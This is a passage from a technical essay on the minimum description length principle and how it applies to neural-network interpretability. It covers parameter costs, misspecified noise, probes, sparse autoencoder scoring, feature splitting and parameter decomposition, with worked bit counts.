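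A time limit doesn't stop accidental weights from counting as structure, though. If we score the activations of one network, its interference weights help predict them on every input, so the best model includes those weights as structure. The theorem on pseudorandom generators avoids this problem by averaging over seeds, so the model can't contain any particular one. An interpretability metric could do the same by treating the training seed as part of the random variable. The explanation would then have to predict activations in networks trained from new seeds, where the useful weights recur but the interference weights don't. To test this, researchers would first have to match the features of different networks, because each training run can arrange them differently.

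## When does minimum description length stop adding structure?

A time limit rules out many programs, but nobody can search through all those that remain. Statisticians therefore restrict the models much further, to families such as polynomials or bell curves, whose code lengths they can calculate. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), they choose the model that gives the shortest combined code for the model and the data. MDL stops adding structure when another parameter takes more bits to describe than it saves in describing the data. This works well if the code describes the noise correctly, but can fail badly otherwise.

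### From Kolmogorov to Rissanen

Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978 with a two-part code (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* presents MDL as a scaled-down version of the theory based on Kolmogorov complexity. MDL replaces that theory's general-purpose programming language with a weaker description method, so we can always calculate the length of the shortest description, but the method misses some patterns. For example, a code based on polynomials can't compress the digits of π.

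MDL also splits the total description length into structure and noise. According to Grünwald, the complexity of the model family measures the structure in the data, and the misfit of the family's best member measures the noise. Plotting misfit against complexity for larger and larger families gives a computable analogue of the structure function.

On Kolmogorov's curve, the total description length stays flat once a model has captured all the structure, so we can't use it to decide where to stop. With ordinary statistical models, the total starts to rise again because extra parameters are an inefficient way to encode noise, and that rise gives us a stopping point.

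### What a parameter costs

The string of 1,000 digits with 333 ones shows how many bits a parameter needs. In Kolmogorov's version, we stated the exact number of ones in about 10 bits, which left 913 bits of noise. If we instead state only the coin's bias, chosen from 32 evenly spaced values, we need 5 bits. Encoding the digits with a bias of 0.333 takes 918 bits, and rounding to the nearest of the 32 values adds only about a tenth of a bit. The total is again 923 bits, but the model is half as long. The other 5 bits of the exact count described chance variation in this particular string, because 1,000 tosses can't determine a coin's bias that precisely.

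The same reasoning gives a general formula. If the allowed values of a parameter are a distance δ apart, stating one takes about log₂(1/δ) bits. Rounding to an allowed value lengthens the description of the data by an amount proportional to Nδ², where N is the number of samples, because the code length is flat at the best-fitting value and curves upwards on either side. Halving δ therefore costs one more bit and removes three quarters of the rounding loss. It stops being worthwhile when the rounding loss is around one bit, which happens when δ is proportional to 1/√N. The parameter then costs log₂ √N bits, plus a constant:

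cost of *k* parameters ≈ (k/2) log₂ N

At 10,000 samples, each parameter costs about 6.6 bits, and at a million it costs about 10.

By standard large-sample theory, a parameter that fits only noise shortens the encoded data by about 0.72 bits on average (half a nat), however large the sample is. A parameter that captures something real shortens it by an amount proportional to the sample size N. With enough data, only the real parameter shortens the data by more than the bits needed to encode the parameter itself, so MDL accepts it and rejects the one that fits noise, as long as the theory's assumptions hold.

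### Codes that never state the parameters

The evenly spaced grid was a choice, and a different grid would favour different coins. Grünwald points out that any hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a very long one in another. If researchers may also choose a new code for every sample size, MDL can select a model that memorises the data. Two later codes reduce this freedom by not encoding the parameters.

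Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) starts from the best fit that a model family can achieve on each possible dataset. For two coin tosses, the best coin for 00 always lands on 0 and gives that string a probability of 1, and the best coin for 11 always lands on 1 and does the same. For 01 and 10, the best coin is fair and gives each string a probability of 1/4. These four numbers add up to 2.5, so NML divides them by 2.5 to get probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Whichever string appears, the resulting code is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, longer than the code we would have chosen with hindsight. In 1987 Yuri Shtarkov proved that no other code has a smaller worst-case excess length.

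For 1,000 tosses the sum is about 40, which adds 5.3 bits and again brings the coin string to 923 bits. Grünwald interprets the sum as the number of distributions that can be distinguished using the data, which here means about 40 coins. A more flexible family can fit more datasets, so its sum is larger and adds more bits. NML thus includes a kind of null comparison, since the number of bits it adds depends on how well the family could have fitted data that never occurred.

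The sum is infinite for many common families, including bell curves with an unknown mean. Grünwald and Roos describe a remedy that gives some parameter values more weight than others, but someone has to choose the weights.

The prequential code, which also gave the estimate of epiplexity from a loss curve, encodes each item using a prediction from the items before it. For a coin, a good rule is to predict 1 with probability (ones so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1). The symbols in 001 then get probabilities 1/2, 3/4 and 1/6, which multiply to 1/16, so the string takes four bits. The rule adds ½ because the raw frequency of ones after two zeros is 0, which would make the code length of a following 1 infinite.

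The prequential code also penalises each parameter. After *i* items, the error in an estimated parameter adds about 1/(2i) nats to the loss on the next prediction. Over N items these losses add up to about ½ ln N nats, which is ½ log₂ N bits. To choose between models, we run each one through the data and keep the one with the smallest total loss. Memorising an item does not reduce the loss on it, because the model predicts the item before learning from it. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023), which applies MDL to the internal representations of neural networks, describes the prequential code as an alternative to NML, which is often intractable or undefined. The result can still depend on the order of the data and on how the model learns.

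### Four directions or twenty?

Suppose we have 10,000 activation vectors in 64 dimensions. Four real directions each contribute a signal with variance 9, and every dimension also has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, so the total variance is 4 × 9 + 64 = 100. One explanation uses four directions, and a rival uses 20.

We can use probabilistic principal component analysis to turn each explanation into a code. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, but it doesn't assign probabilities. Tipping and Bishop show in *Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* how to find the same directions by maximum likelihood. Their model treats each vector as the sum of a mean, a random combination of *q* directions, and noise with equal variance in every dimension.

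In 64 dimensions, *q* directions take 64q − q(q − 1)/2 parameters. We subtract the second term because rotating the directions among themselves doesn't change the distribution. Four directions take 250 parameters and 20 take 1,090. Both models also need a noise variance and a mean, so the larger model has 840 more parameters. At ½ log₂ 10,000 = 6.64 bits each, the extra parameters take about 5,600 bits.

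| | 4 directions | 20 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 40% | 58% |
| Parameters, without the mean | 251 | 1,091 |
| Cost of those parameters | 1,700 bits | 7,200 bits |
| Bits saved on the data, compared with 4 directions | 0 | about 800 |

The larger model is much better by variance explained, since its 16 extra directions remove 30% of the remaining squared error. But they save only about 800 bits, because the description must still encode the strength of each direction in each vector. The extra directions are the ones in which this sample's noise happened to vary most, about 10% more than average, while it varied about 4% less than average in the remaining 44. Knowing these differences shortens the description of a vector by only 0.08 bits.

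MDL therefore stops at four directions, by a margin of about 4,800 bits. This is justified because the larger model would need about 750 more bits than the smaller one on 10,000 new vectors. MDL also keeps the real directions by a wide margin, since going from three directions to four adds about 400 bits and saves about 44,000.

The 5,600-bit penalty for the extra directions is approximate, because the formula drops constants and, as Grünwald warns, assumes far fewer parameters than samples. Grünwald and Roos add that the coefficient of log N can be smaller for irregular models. The model with 20 directions is irregular here, because a direction with no real strength could point anywhere, so an efficient code would specify it less precisely. But the penalty would have to fall to a seventh of its value before the extra directions shortened the total description.

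### When the noise has a different shape

The calculation relied on a code that described the noise correctly. We can keep that code and change the real noise in two ways, leaving the average variance at 1.

In the first variation, the noise is correlated across dimensions. Each value has a correlation of 0.3 with the value in the next dimension, 0.09 with the one after that, and so on. In the second, the noise has heavy tails, with a variance of 0.5 in 99% of the vectors and 50.5 in the other 1%.

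| True noise | Saved by the 16 extra directions | Their cost | Effect on 10,000 new vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and Gaussian | 800 bits | 5,600 bits | 750 bits longer |
| Correlated | 28,000 bits | 5,600 bits | 28,000 bits shorter |
| Heavy-tailed | 21,000 bits | 5,600 bits | 18,000 bits longer |

These figures are approximate, but the margins are large. MDL now adds all 16 extra directions in both cases, although only four directions carry a signal.

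With correlated noise, the extra directions describe a real pattern and also compress new data, but they are still a poor explanation. MDL would keep adding directions until it had nearly 40, even though a single number, 0.3, describes the pattern completely. Anyone who treated each direction as a feature would report dozens of features that don't exist. Including a parameter for the correlation in the code would take about seven bits and save about 40,000, and the extra directions would then no longer shorten the description.

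With heavy-tailed noise, the extra directions come entirely from chance. About half of the noise variance comes from roughly 100 of the 10,000 vectors, which are too few to spread it evenly over 60 dimensions, so some directions have much more variance than others. The code assumes that all the vectors are equally noisy. Under that assumption, chance would almost never produce differences this large, so MDL adds directions to describe them. The model therefore overfits and fails on new data, where the noisiest vectors point in other directions.

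### Results on wrong models

Peter Grünwald and his co-authors have studied this kind of failure since the early 2000s. Grünwald calls the failures "a bit ironic" because Rissanen didn't want MDL to depend on any model being true.

Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* proves that a common form of two-part MDL can keep choosing a bad classifier however much data it gets. Their setting has one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. The code wrongly treats each classifier as equally likely to err on every input. The bad classifiers are always right on easy inputs but do no better than guessing on hard ones.

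Suppose the construction has 10,000 examples, of which 7,000 are hard, and the good classifier errs on 20% of all 10,000. Specifying which labels it gets wrong takes about 7,200 bits. A bad classifier guesses at random on the hard examples, so it errs on 35% of new examples. But among about 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ such classifiers, we can expect one to guess all 7,000 hard labels correctly by luck. Specifying which one takes a little over 7,000 bits, and it makes no errors on these examples that need describing. It therefore gets a better MDL score than the good classifier, even though its "structure" only records random guesses.

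More data doesn't help, because both description lengths grow at the same rate. When the best possible error is 0.2, the classifier MDL selects can have an error of up to about 0.36. An infinite supply of bad classifiers is artificial. Grünwald and Langford also mention a simple alternative rule that eventually finds the best classifier.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports a similar failure in ordinary regression. It studies Bayesian model selection, which is closely related to MDL because averaging over a family's parameters also gives a code that doesn't specify their values. The outcome depended on four variables, and the method could use up to 50. The method worked very well when the noise level was the same everywhere, as the models assumed.

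They then set all the variables and the outcome to exactly zero in about half of the data points, and doubled the noise variance in the rest. The best model still used four variables, and it fit the zeroed points exactly. But the method now chose models with far too many variables and predicted badly. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed even more data when 100 variables were available. Cross-validation also had severe problems, as did two standard penalties on the number of parameters, including BIC, whose penalty is ½ log N per parameter.

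The extra variables helped because they accidentally compensated for the error in the noise model. Bayesian prediction averages over many sets of coefficients. Where every variable is zero, all of these sets predict an outcome near zero, but elsewhere their predictions differ. The averaged predictive distribution is therefore narrow at the noiseless points and wider elsewhere, which mimics the unequal noise. This average can compress the data better than the best single model in the family, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression.

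Grünwald and Roos state the guarantee behind most proofs that MDL works, which is that hypercompression is very unlikely when the true distribution is among the candidates. The chance that any particular rival encodes the data in at least *m* fewer bits than the true distribution is at most 2⁻ᵐ. If the true distribution is not among the candidates, the same guarantee does not hold for the best approximation to it.

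Grünwald and van Ommen propose fixing this by giving the data less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, so each bit saved on the data counts as only η bits. Ordinary Bayesian or MDL methods can't choose η reliably, so Grünwald and van Ommen use an algorithm called SafeBayes. One version goes through the data in order, as a prequential code does, but scores the average loss of individual models instead of the loss of their averaged prediction. This removes the advantage of mixing, and the algorithm keeps the η with the smallest total loss.

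In a related example with polynomials and 100 data points, SafeBayes selected an η of about 0.4. In the main experiments it soon converged on four variables, and it did only slightly worse than the standard method when the models were correct. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they deliberately chose a hard test, and say more study is needed to find out whether real data behave this way. Grünwald and Roos report that a later thesis found the problem in some real datasets, and they expect the repair to work for MDL in general.

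In the example with heavy-tailed noise, the 16 extra directions no longer shorten the total description when η falls below about 0.26. The four real directions would still shorten it easily, since each saves over 40,000 bits. Weaker real directions might not, because η reduces their savings too. It is better to correct the noise code when we know what is wrong with it, and to use η to protect against errors we don't know about.

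### Description length for probes

Interpretability researchers first applied these ideas widely to probes. A probe can score well because the activations contain the property it predicts, or because the probe is powerful enough to learn almost anything.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this with random labels. To check a probe for parts of speech, they gave every distinct word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. They found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar part-of-speech accuracy. This control task randomises the labels and leaves the network unchanged, unlike the null models discussed earlier, which randomise the network.

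Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, scored probes by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of by accuracy. This score reflects both the accuracy a probe reaches and the effort needed to reach it. They report that it gives more informative and more stable results than standard probes.

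Code length can separate real labels from random ones when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a text has 100,000 words, 10,000 of them distinct, and each distinct word is randomly assigned one of 32 tags. A large probe might eventually memorise these tags almost perfectly. But no probe can predict a word's tag better than chance the first time the word appears, so encoding the tags takes at least 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 bits. Real tags can take far fewer because they follow rules that carry over from one word to another.

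*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later raised doubts about control tasks. It tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. The probe scored about 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If the activations identify each word, they already contain most of what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag.

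Researchers still use control tasks but choose more carefully what to randomise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

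Neither method shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Random networks could also give short codes, because they pass on information from their input.

### What MDL demands of a metric

An MDL score has to count the bits for every part of an explanation, including the values it specifies for each input. In the example with equal Gaussian noise, suppose we round the activations to the nearest 0.1 and leave out the strengths of the directions. Each strength takes about 5.4 bits, so the 16 extra directions would seem to save about 860,000 bits instead of 800. A score based on reconstruction error alone omits the strengths, as would an SAE score that counted only the dictionary and the errors.

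The metric also needs a declared code for the residual, because the number of directions worth adding depends on it. With correlated noise, four directions were worth adding under one residual code and nearly 40 under another. Researchers should therefore try better descriptions of the noise before they add features. They can compare the options by total length. Four directions and a correlation parameter give a shorter description than 20 directions and equal noise. Researchers should fix the set of codes before seeing the results, since a code designed afterwards can make almost any explanation look short.

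Finally, the score should be reported with its sample size. Suppose there is a fifth real direction whose signal has only a tenth of the noise variance. With 10,000 vectors, including it would save fewer than 100 bits and add about 400, so MDL would leave it out. With a million vectors, it would save about 3,300 bits and add 600, so MDL would include it. The network is the same in both cases, so a short list of features from a small sample doesn't mean that the network has few features.

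The sample size must also be the number of independent observations. If we copied each of the 10,000 vectors ten times and treated the copies as new data, the 16 useless directions would appear to shorten the description of the data by 7,800 bits, while the bits needed to describe the directions would rise only to 7,000. MDL would then add them, even though the noise code was correct. Activations from neighbouring words can be similar enough to cause the same error on a smaller scale.

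## What happens when sparse autoencoders are scored in bits?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can serve as a two-part code, with the dictionary in the first part and the feature strengths and errors in the second. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed choosing between SAEs by the length of such a code instead of by sparsity alone. Its calculations leave out the dictionary and the errors, and including them can change the results a lot.

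### A message about activations

Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a sender conveying a network's activations to a receiver. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder, which contains the dictionary, and then lists the active features and their strengths for each token. The receiver adds up the corresponding directions to get an approximate copy of each activation. Sender and receiver agree in advance on how large the error may be. The MDL-SAE is the SAE with the shortest message among those that stay within this limit.

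If L₀ features are active on a token, out of a dictionary of D, the message for that token needs at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits

where B is the number of bits for one feature strength and log₂ D is the number needed to say which feature it belongs to. A public SAE for GPT-2 small has 25,000 features, about 65 of them active at a time. With 7 bits per strength, the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the SAE, which explains only 93% of the variance.

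The formula also shows why the sparsest SAE isn't always the best. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active feature, so it shortens this message only if the number of active features falls from 65 to 62 or fewer.

A short message can still be impossible to understand, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity, which means that we can explain several active features together by explaining each one separately. An ordinary SAE meets it because each active feature adds its own vector to the reconstruction. If features could interact freely, we might have to study more than 300 million pairs in a dictionary of 25,000 features. Because of this requirement, Ayonrinde and colleagues also encode each feature as if it were independent of the others.

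The researchers tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same squared error, rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits, and calculated the length of the message. The message was long for narrow SAEs with many active features, which represented small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns. It was also long for very wide SAEs with few active features, because there were so many features to choose from. Those features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The shortest message came from an SAE in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single simple dataset, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

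### Memorisation and the cost of a dictionary

The most extreme SAE would have a separate dictionary entry for every activation, with only one entry active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that this would take 13,993 bits per token for GPT-2, but that figure doesn't follow from their formula. They assume one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,257. Picking an entry then takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 = 1,999 bits, and its strength takes 7 more, which makes 2,006. The reported figure is 7 × 1,999, the product of two numbers that the formula adds.

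Memorisation still scores worse than the real SAE (2,006 bits against 1,405), but only because the imagined dictionary covers about 10⁶⁰² possible texts, nearly all of which nobody will ever write. Memorising a dataset of ten million tokens takes at most ten million entries. Picking one takes 23 bits, so the message is about 30 bits per token and has no error. By the formula, this useless SAE scores more than 45 times better than the real one.

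We can rule out memorisation only by including the dictionary in the bit count. Each entry is a vector of 768 numbers, which takes 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number (7 bits plus a sign). Memorisation needs one entry per token, so it takes more than 6,100 bits per token, and we might as well send the activations themselves. More data doesn't reduce the bits per token, because the dictionary grows with the data.

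Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length but then drop it, because its size is fixed while the dataset can grow. Dropping it is reasonable for one dictionary and a very large dataset, but not for comparing dictionaries of different widths, because wider ones can memorise more. The omission also affects the MNIST experiment, where counting the dictionary would have lengthened the description most for the widest SAEs. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) shows how to account for the dictionary during training, with separate penalties for the error, the feature strengths and each dictionary entry in use.

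### The full account

The score also omits the bits needed to encode the reconstruction error, because the receiver accepts any reconstruction within the tolerance. We can still rank SAEs with equal error, but we can't tell whether any of them shortens the full description of the activations.

Suppose that GPT-2's activations vary independently and equally in all 768 dimensions, and that both the activations and the SAE's errors are normally distributed. If the SAE explains 93% of the variance, its error has 7% of the original variance. Encoding the error instead of the activation then takes ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 fewer bits per dimension, or 1,473 fewer bits per token, however finely we round the numbers. The dictionary has 25,000 × 768 numbers. At 8 bits each, slightly fewer than MDL usually assigns per parameter for a million samples, they take about 154 million bits.

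| Bits per token | Over 1 million tokens | Over 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by encoding the error instead of the activation | 1,473 | 1,473 |
| Spent on active features and strengths | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Spent on the dictionary | 154 | 15 |
| Net saving | −86 | 53 |

The SAE makes the description longer until we have a little over two million tokens, and even then it saves very little. This is much less impressive than explaining 93% of the variance, or shortening a message from 5,376 bits to 1,405.

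The balance also depends on how we encode the message. The formula lists the 65 active features one by one, which takes 950 bits, but their order carries no information. There are about 2⁶⁴⁸ unordered sets of 65 features out of 25,000, so a better code needs only 648 bits. For the same SAE, that raises the saving before counting the dictionary from 68 bits per token to about 370.

### One direction with most of the variance

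Real activations don't vary equally in all directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that about 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2 lies along a single direction. A few extremely large values, called massive activations, cause this. They occur in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. An SAE could therefore explain 93% of the variance by capturing most of the variance along that direction and nothing else, which would save about two bits per token instead of 1,473.

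The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 did much better than this, but their scores were still misleading. They explained 99.6% of the total variance but missed about 14% of the variance outside the main direction. If variance were equal in all directions, 99.6% would imply a saving of about 3,060 bits per token. If we treat the main direction separately and assume equal variance only in the other 767, the saving is about 1,100 bits. These SAEs had 3,072 features with 64 active, so the message takes 1,189 bits with the ordered list and about 890 without it. The SAEs therefore shorten the description only without the ordered list. In a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

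The same experiments show that two SAEs can have almost the same code length even though one contains many more accidents of training. An SAE can build the main direction from one feature or from several that partly cancel, and SAEs trained from different random seeds built it differently. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the network's loss rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

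Adding a penalty on feature strengths raised the share of top features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. But the error barely changed, and the number of active features only fell from 64.0 to 63.5. The message became less than 1% shorter by the formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues. A code that used more bits for larger strengths might separate the two kinds of SAE better, because features that point only partly along the main direction need larger strengths to reproduce it.

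Even a large saving would not show that the network had learned anything, since SAEs also reconstruct the activations of random networks fairly well.

### When should a feature split?

As dictionaries grow, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, can split into separate features for its digits and letters. Some splits reflect useful distinctions, but others produce dozens of features for the letter P in slightly different contexts.

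Ayonrinde and colleagues study splitting with two features, A and B, that are either on or off. One SAE has a direction for each. The other has three directions, for A alone, B alone and both together. The two SAEs give identical reconstructions, but the one with three directions always has fewer active features on average, so a preference for sparsity always favours the split. Counting bits gives a different answer, as we can see by letting A and B each occur on 10% of tokens:

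| A and B occur together on | Active features, two directions | Active features, three directions | Bits, two directions | Bits, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Splitting saves bits only if A and B occur together often enough. The savings must also offset the bits added by the extra direction. For GPT-2, the direction adds 6,144 bits, so at a saving of 0.079 bits per token, this takes about 78,000 tokens.

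This argument depends on encoding each feature separately. Both SAEs describe the same four situations, so a code that accounted for correlations between features would need the same number of bits for each. Their scores would then differ only because of their dictionaries, and the SAE with two directions would always score better.

The result also depends on the features having no strengths. If each strength took 7 bits to encode, the combined direction would save 0.07 bits per token in the independent case, more than the 0.016 bits it loses in the table. But a single combined direction would reconstruct A and B badly if their strengths varied separately. The example therefore shows that counting bits can discourage splitting, but not how often it would do so in a real SAE.

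A related problem arises when one concept includes another. An SAE can have features for "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together, or it can have a feature for "animal" and another for "bird" that can be active only when the first is. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the second arrangement always takes fewer bits in their model, but the difference is tiny for rare features. If 10% of tokens concern animals and 2% concern birds, the description length falls from 0.544 to 0.541 bits per token.

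Ordinary SAE training discourages this arrangement because the arrangement makes more features active. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that if training minimises the error plus a penalty on feature strengths, an optimal SAE never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is. "Bird" and "animal" therefore can't both be features in an optimal SAE. With an extremely wide dictionary, the optimum gives every distinct direction in the data its own feature, which is close to memorisation. So we can't conclude from feature splitting that a network lacks broad concepts, because the training objective produces splitting by itself.

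Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that features can be more stable than this suggests. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes. In hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, each level was recovered best by one of the two largest SAEs. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. Their theory limits how many features can be active but doesn't reward using fewer, which probably explains why broad and narrow features can coexist in it but not in Dorrell's.

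Other researchers have changed the SAE itself:

- *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives broad features their own smaller SAEs, which run only when the broad feature is active. This closely matches the code for animals and birds.
- Matryoshka SAEs train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, so broad features can't rely on narrower ones to cover for them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this reduced a measure of absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases, from 0.49 to 0.05. Variance explained fell by two percentage points.
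- *Tree SAE* (2026) links parent and child features explicitly, and reports better results than Matryoshka SAEs on measures of hierarchy, especially with small dictionaries.

These comparisons measure splitting and absorption, not whether the new SAEs also give shorter descriptions. Decomposing the weights instead of the activations may avoid splitting altogether, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports for its method.

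### Features with more than one dimension

A continuous feature can split too. InceptionV1, an early image network, detects curves at every angle, and SAEs represent them with many features that each respond to a narrow range of angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaced single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on together. One block covered all the angles, and a curve's angle determined its position within the block.

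Fel and colleagues compare blocks with ordinary SAEs using a fuller code than Ayonrinde and colleagues do. The code has four parts: which blocks are active, the strengths within them, the remaining error, and each activation's share of the dictionary. Blocks make the first part much shorter. Choosing 8 of 4,096 four-direction blocks takes 81 bits, while choosing 32 of 16,384 separate directions takes 330 bits. On activations from DINOv3, a recent image model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions. In the design with the clearest result, the best block size was two to four directions. Fel and colleagues warn that description length changes little near the best size, so the advantage of blocks is more reliable than any exact size.

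Their score doesn't count the bits needed to describe every detail of the reconstruction error. To decide how much error to allow, they degraded the activations and measured how well simple classifiers still performed. Losing 20% of the variance hardly affected classification or segmentation (labelling the regions of an image), but depth estimation could tolerate a loss of only about 10%. What counts as noise in their code therefore depends on the task, and an error that is harmless for classification may still contain information about depth.

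### Can the shortest code mix concepts?

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue that a short description can make features harder to interpret. They treat SAE training as a compromise between message length and the error that remains, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) does, and they assume that the receiver already has the dictionary. If two concepts often occur together, the SAE can reduce the error without lengthening the message by combining them into one feature. Mencattini and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that whenever the best SAE combines concepts this way, an SAE with one concept per feature must have either more active features or more error.

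Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary doesn't solve this problem, because when two concepts always occur together, one combined direction takes half as many bits to store as two separate ones. Requiring independent additivity doesn't rule out the combined feature either, because it still adds its own vector to the reconstruction. MDL can justify the combined feature as a description of the data, but finding out how the network would respond to one concept without the other requires two features.

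### Is the error noise?

The full account treated the SAE's error as noise that follows a simple bell curve. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark tested how well this error can be predicted from the original activation, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over dimensions, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

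The first result is weaker evidence of structure than it appears. If one dimension of the activations contains only random noise and the SAE ignores it, the error in that dimension equals the activation. A linear function of the activation then predicts the error perfectly, even though the error is pure noise. The receiver also couldn't use this prediction, because it requires the activation that the sender is trying to convey.

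To shorten the message, we have to predict the error from something the receiver already has. Engels and colleagues tried the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network, and these outputs predicted between 6% and 10% of the error in the SAE they tested. A 10% reduction in variance saves only about 0.08 bits per dimension.

The second result is more useful because it shows that the size of the error varies systematically between tokens. If the error's variance is half the average on half of the tokens and one and a half times the average on the rest, one extra bit can identify which kind of token to expect. With 768 dimensions, this saves about 80 bits, more than the SAE's 68-bit margin in the simple account. A code that ignores these differences could also lead MDL to add useless features, as happened with heavy-tailed noise.

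The tokens that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did, and some of the error may remain at any size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma 2 9B. On that curve, the unexplained share of the variance falls from about 31% at 16,000 features to 25% at 131,000, and eventually levels off at 18.6%. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the SAEs anyone measured. It also applies only to this training method, so it doesn't prove that the remaining error is noise.

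As the dictionary grew, the part of the error that a linear function couldn't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part contains few features that a larger SAE could still learn. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The new SAEs explained 41% of the variance in the unpredictable part and 46% in the predictable part, and automatic explanations of their features were about five percentage points less accurate for the unpredictable part. These differences are modest, and since an SAE could explain 41% of the variance in the unpredictable part, it isn't clear that this part is noise.

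We would need to know how much of real noise the same SAE could explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes such a control by Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs of increasing width on random vectors. According to their fitted exponents, making the dictionary 16 times wider roughly halves the width-dependent part of the error for GPT-2's activations, but reduces it by only about a tenth for random vectors. This suggests that wider SAEs were finding structure in GPT-2, although it doesn't show what remains in their errors.

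Some of the predictable error probably consists of features the dictionary had no room for. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for the same model. The clinical SAEs left less error, and a linear function could predict less of it.

Engels and colleagues also measured how the errors affect the network. They replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, then added back either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error. Each part restored the network's performance roughly in proportion to its size. So the unpredictable part matters to the network, but random errors of the same size might matter just as much. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier finding that SAE errors did more damage than random changes of equal size. In later experiments, this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference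 between two real activations.

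## Can description length find mechanisms in the weights?

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so some researchers have tried to find mechanisms by splitting up the weights directly while keeping a kind of description length short. That length covers only what the network uses on one input at a time. We have to work out separately how long the whole explanation is and where the noise in the weights ends up.

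### Writing the weights as a sum

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of others, called parameter components, each of which can involve any layer. For each input, APD estimates how strongly each component affects the output, then runs the network again with only the most influential components switched on. Training reduces three losses:

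- **Faithfulness:** the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality:** the difference between the original output and the output of the few components that are switched on.
- **Simplicity:** a penalty that approximates the total rank of those components.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one, so a 768 × 768 matrix of rank one can be described with 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

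Braun and colleagues derive the last two losses from a code length. If there are C components, each one that is active on an input takes

log₂ C + α × rank bits

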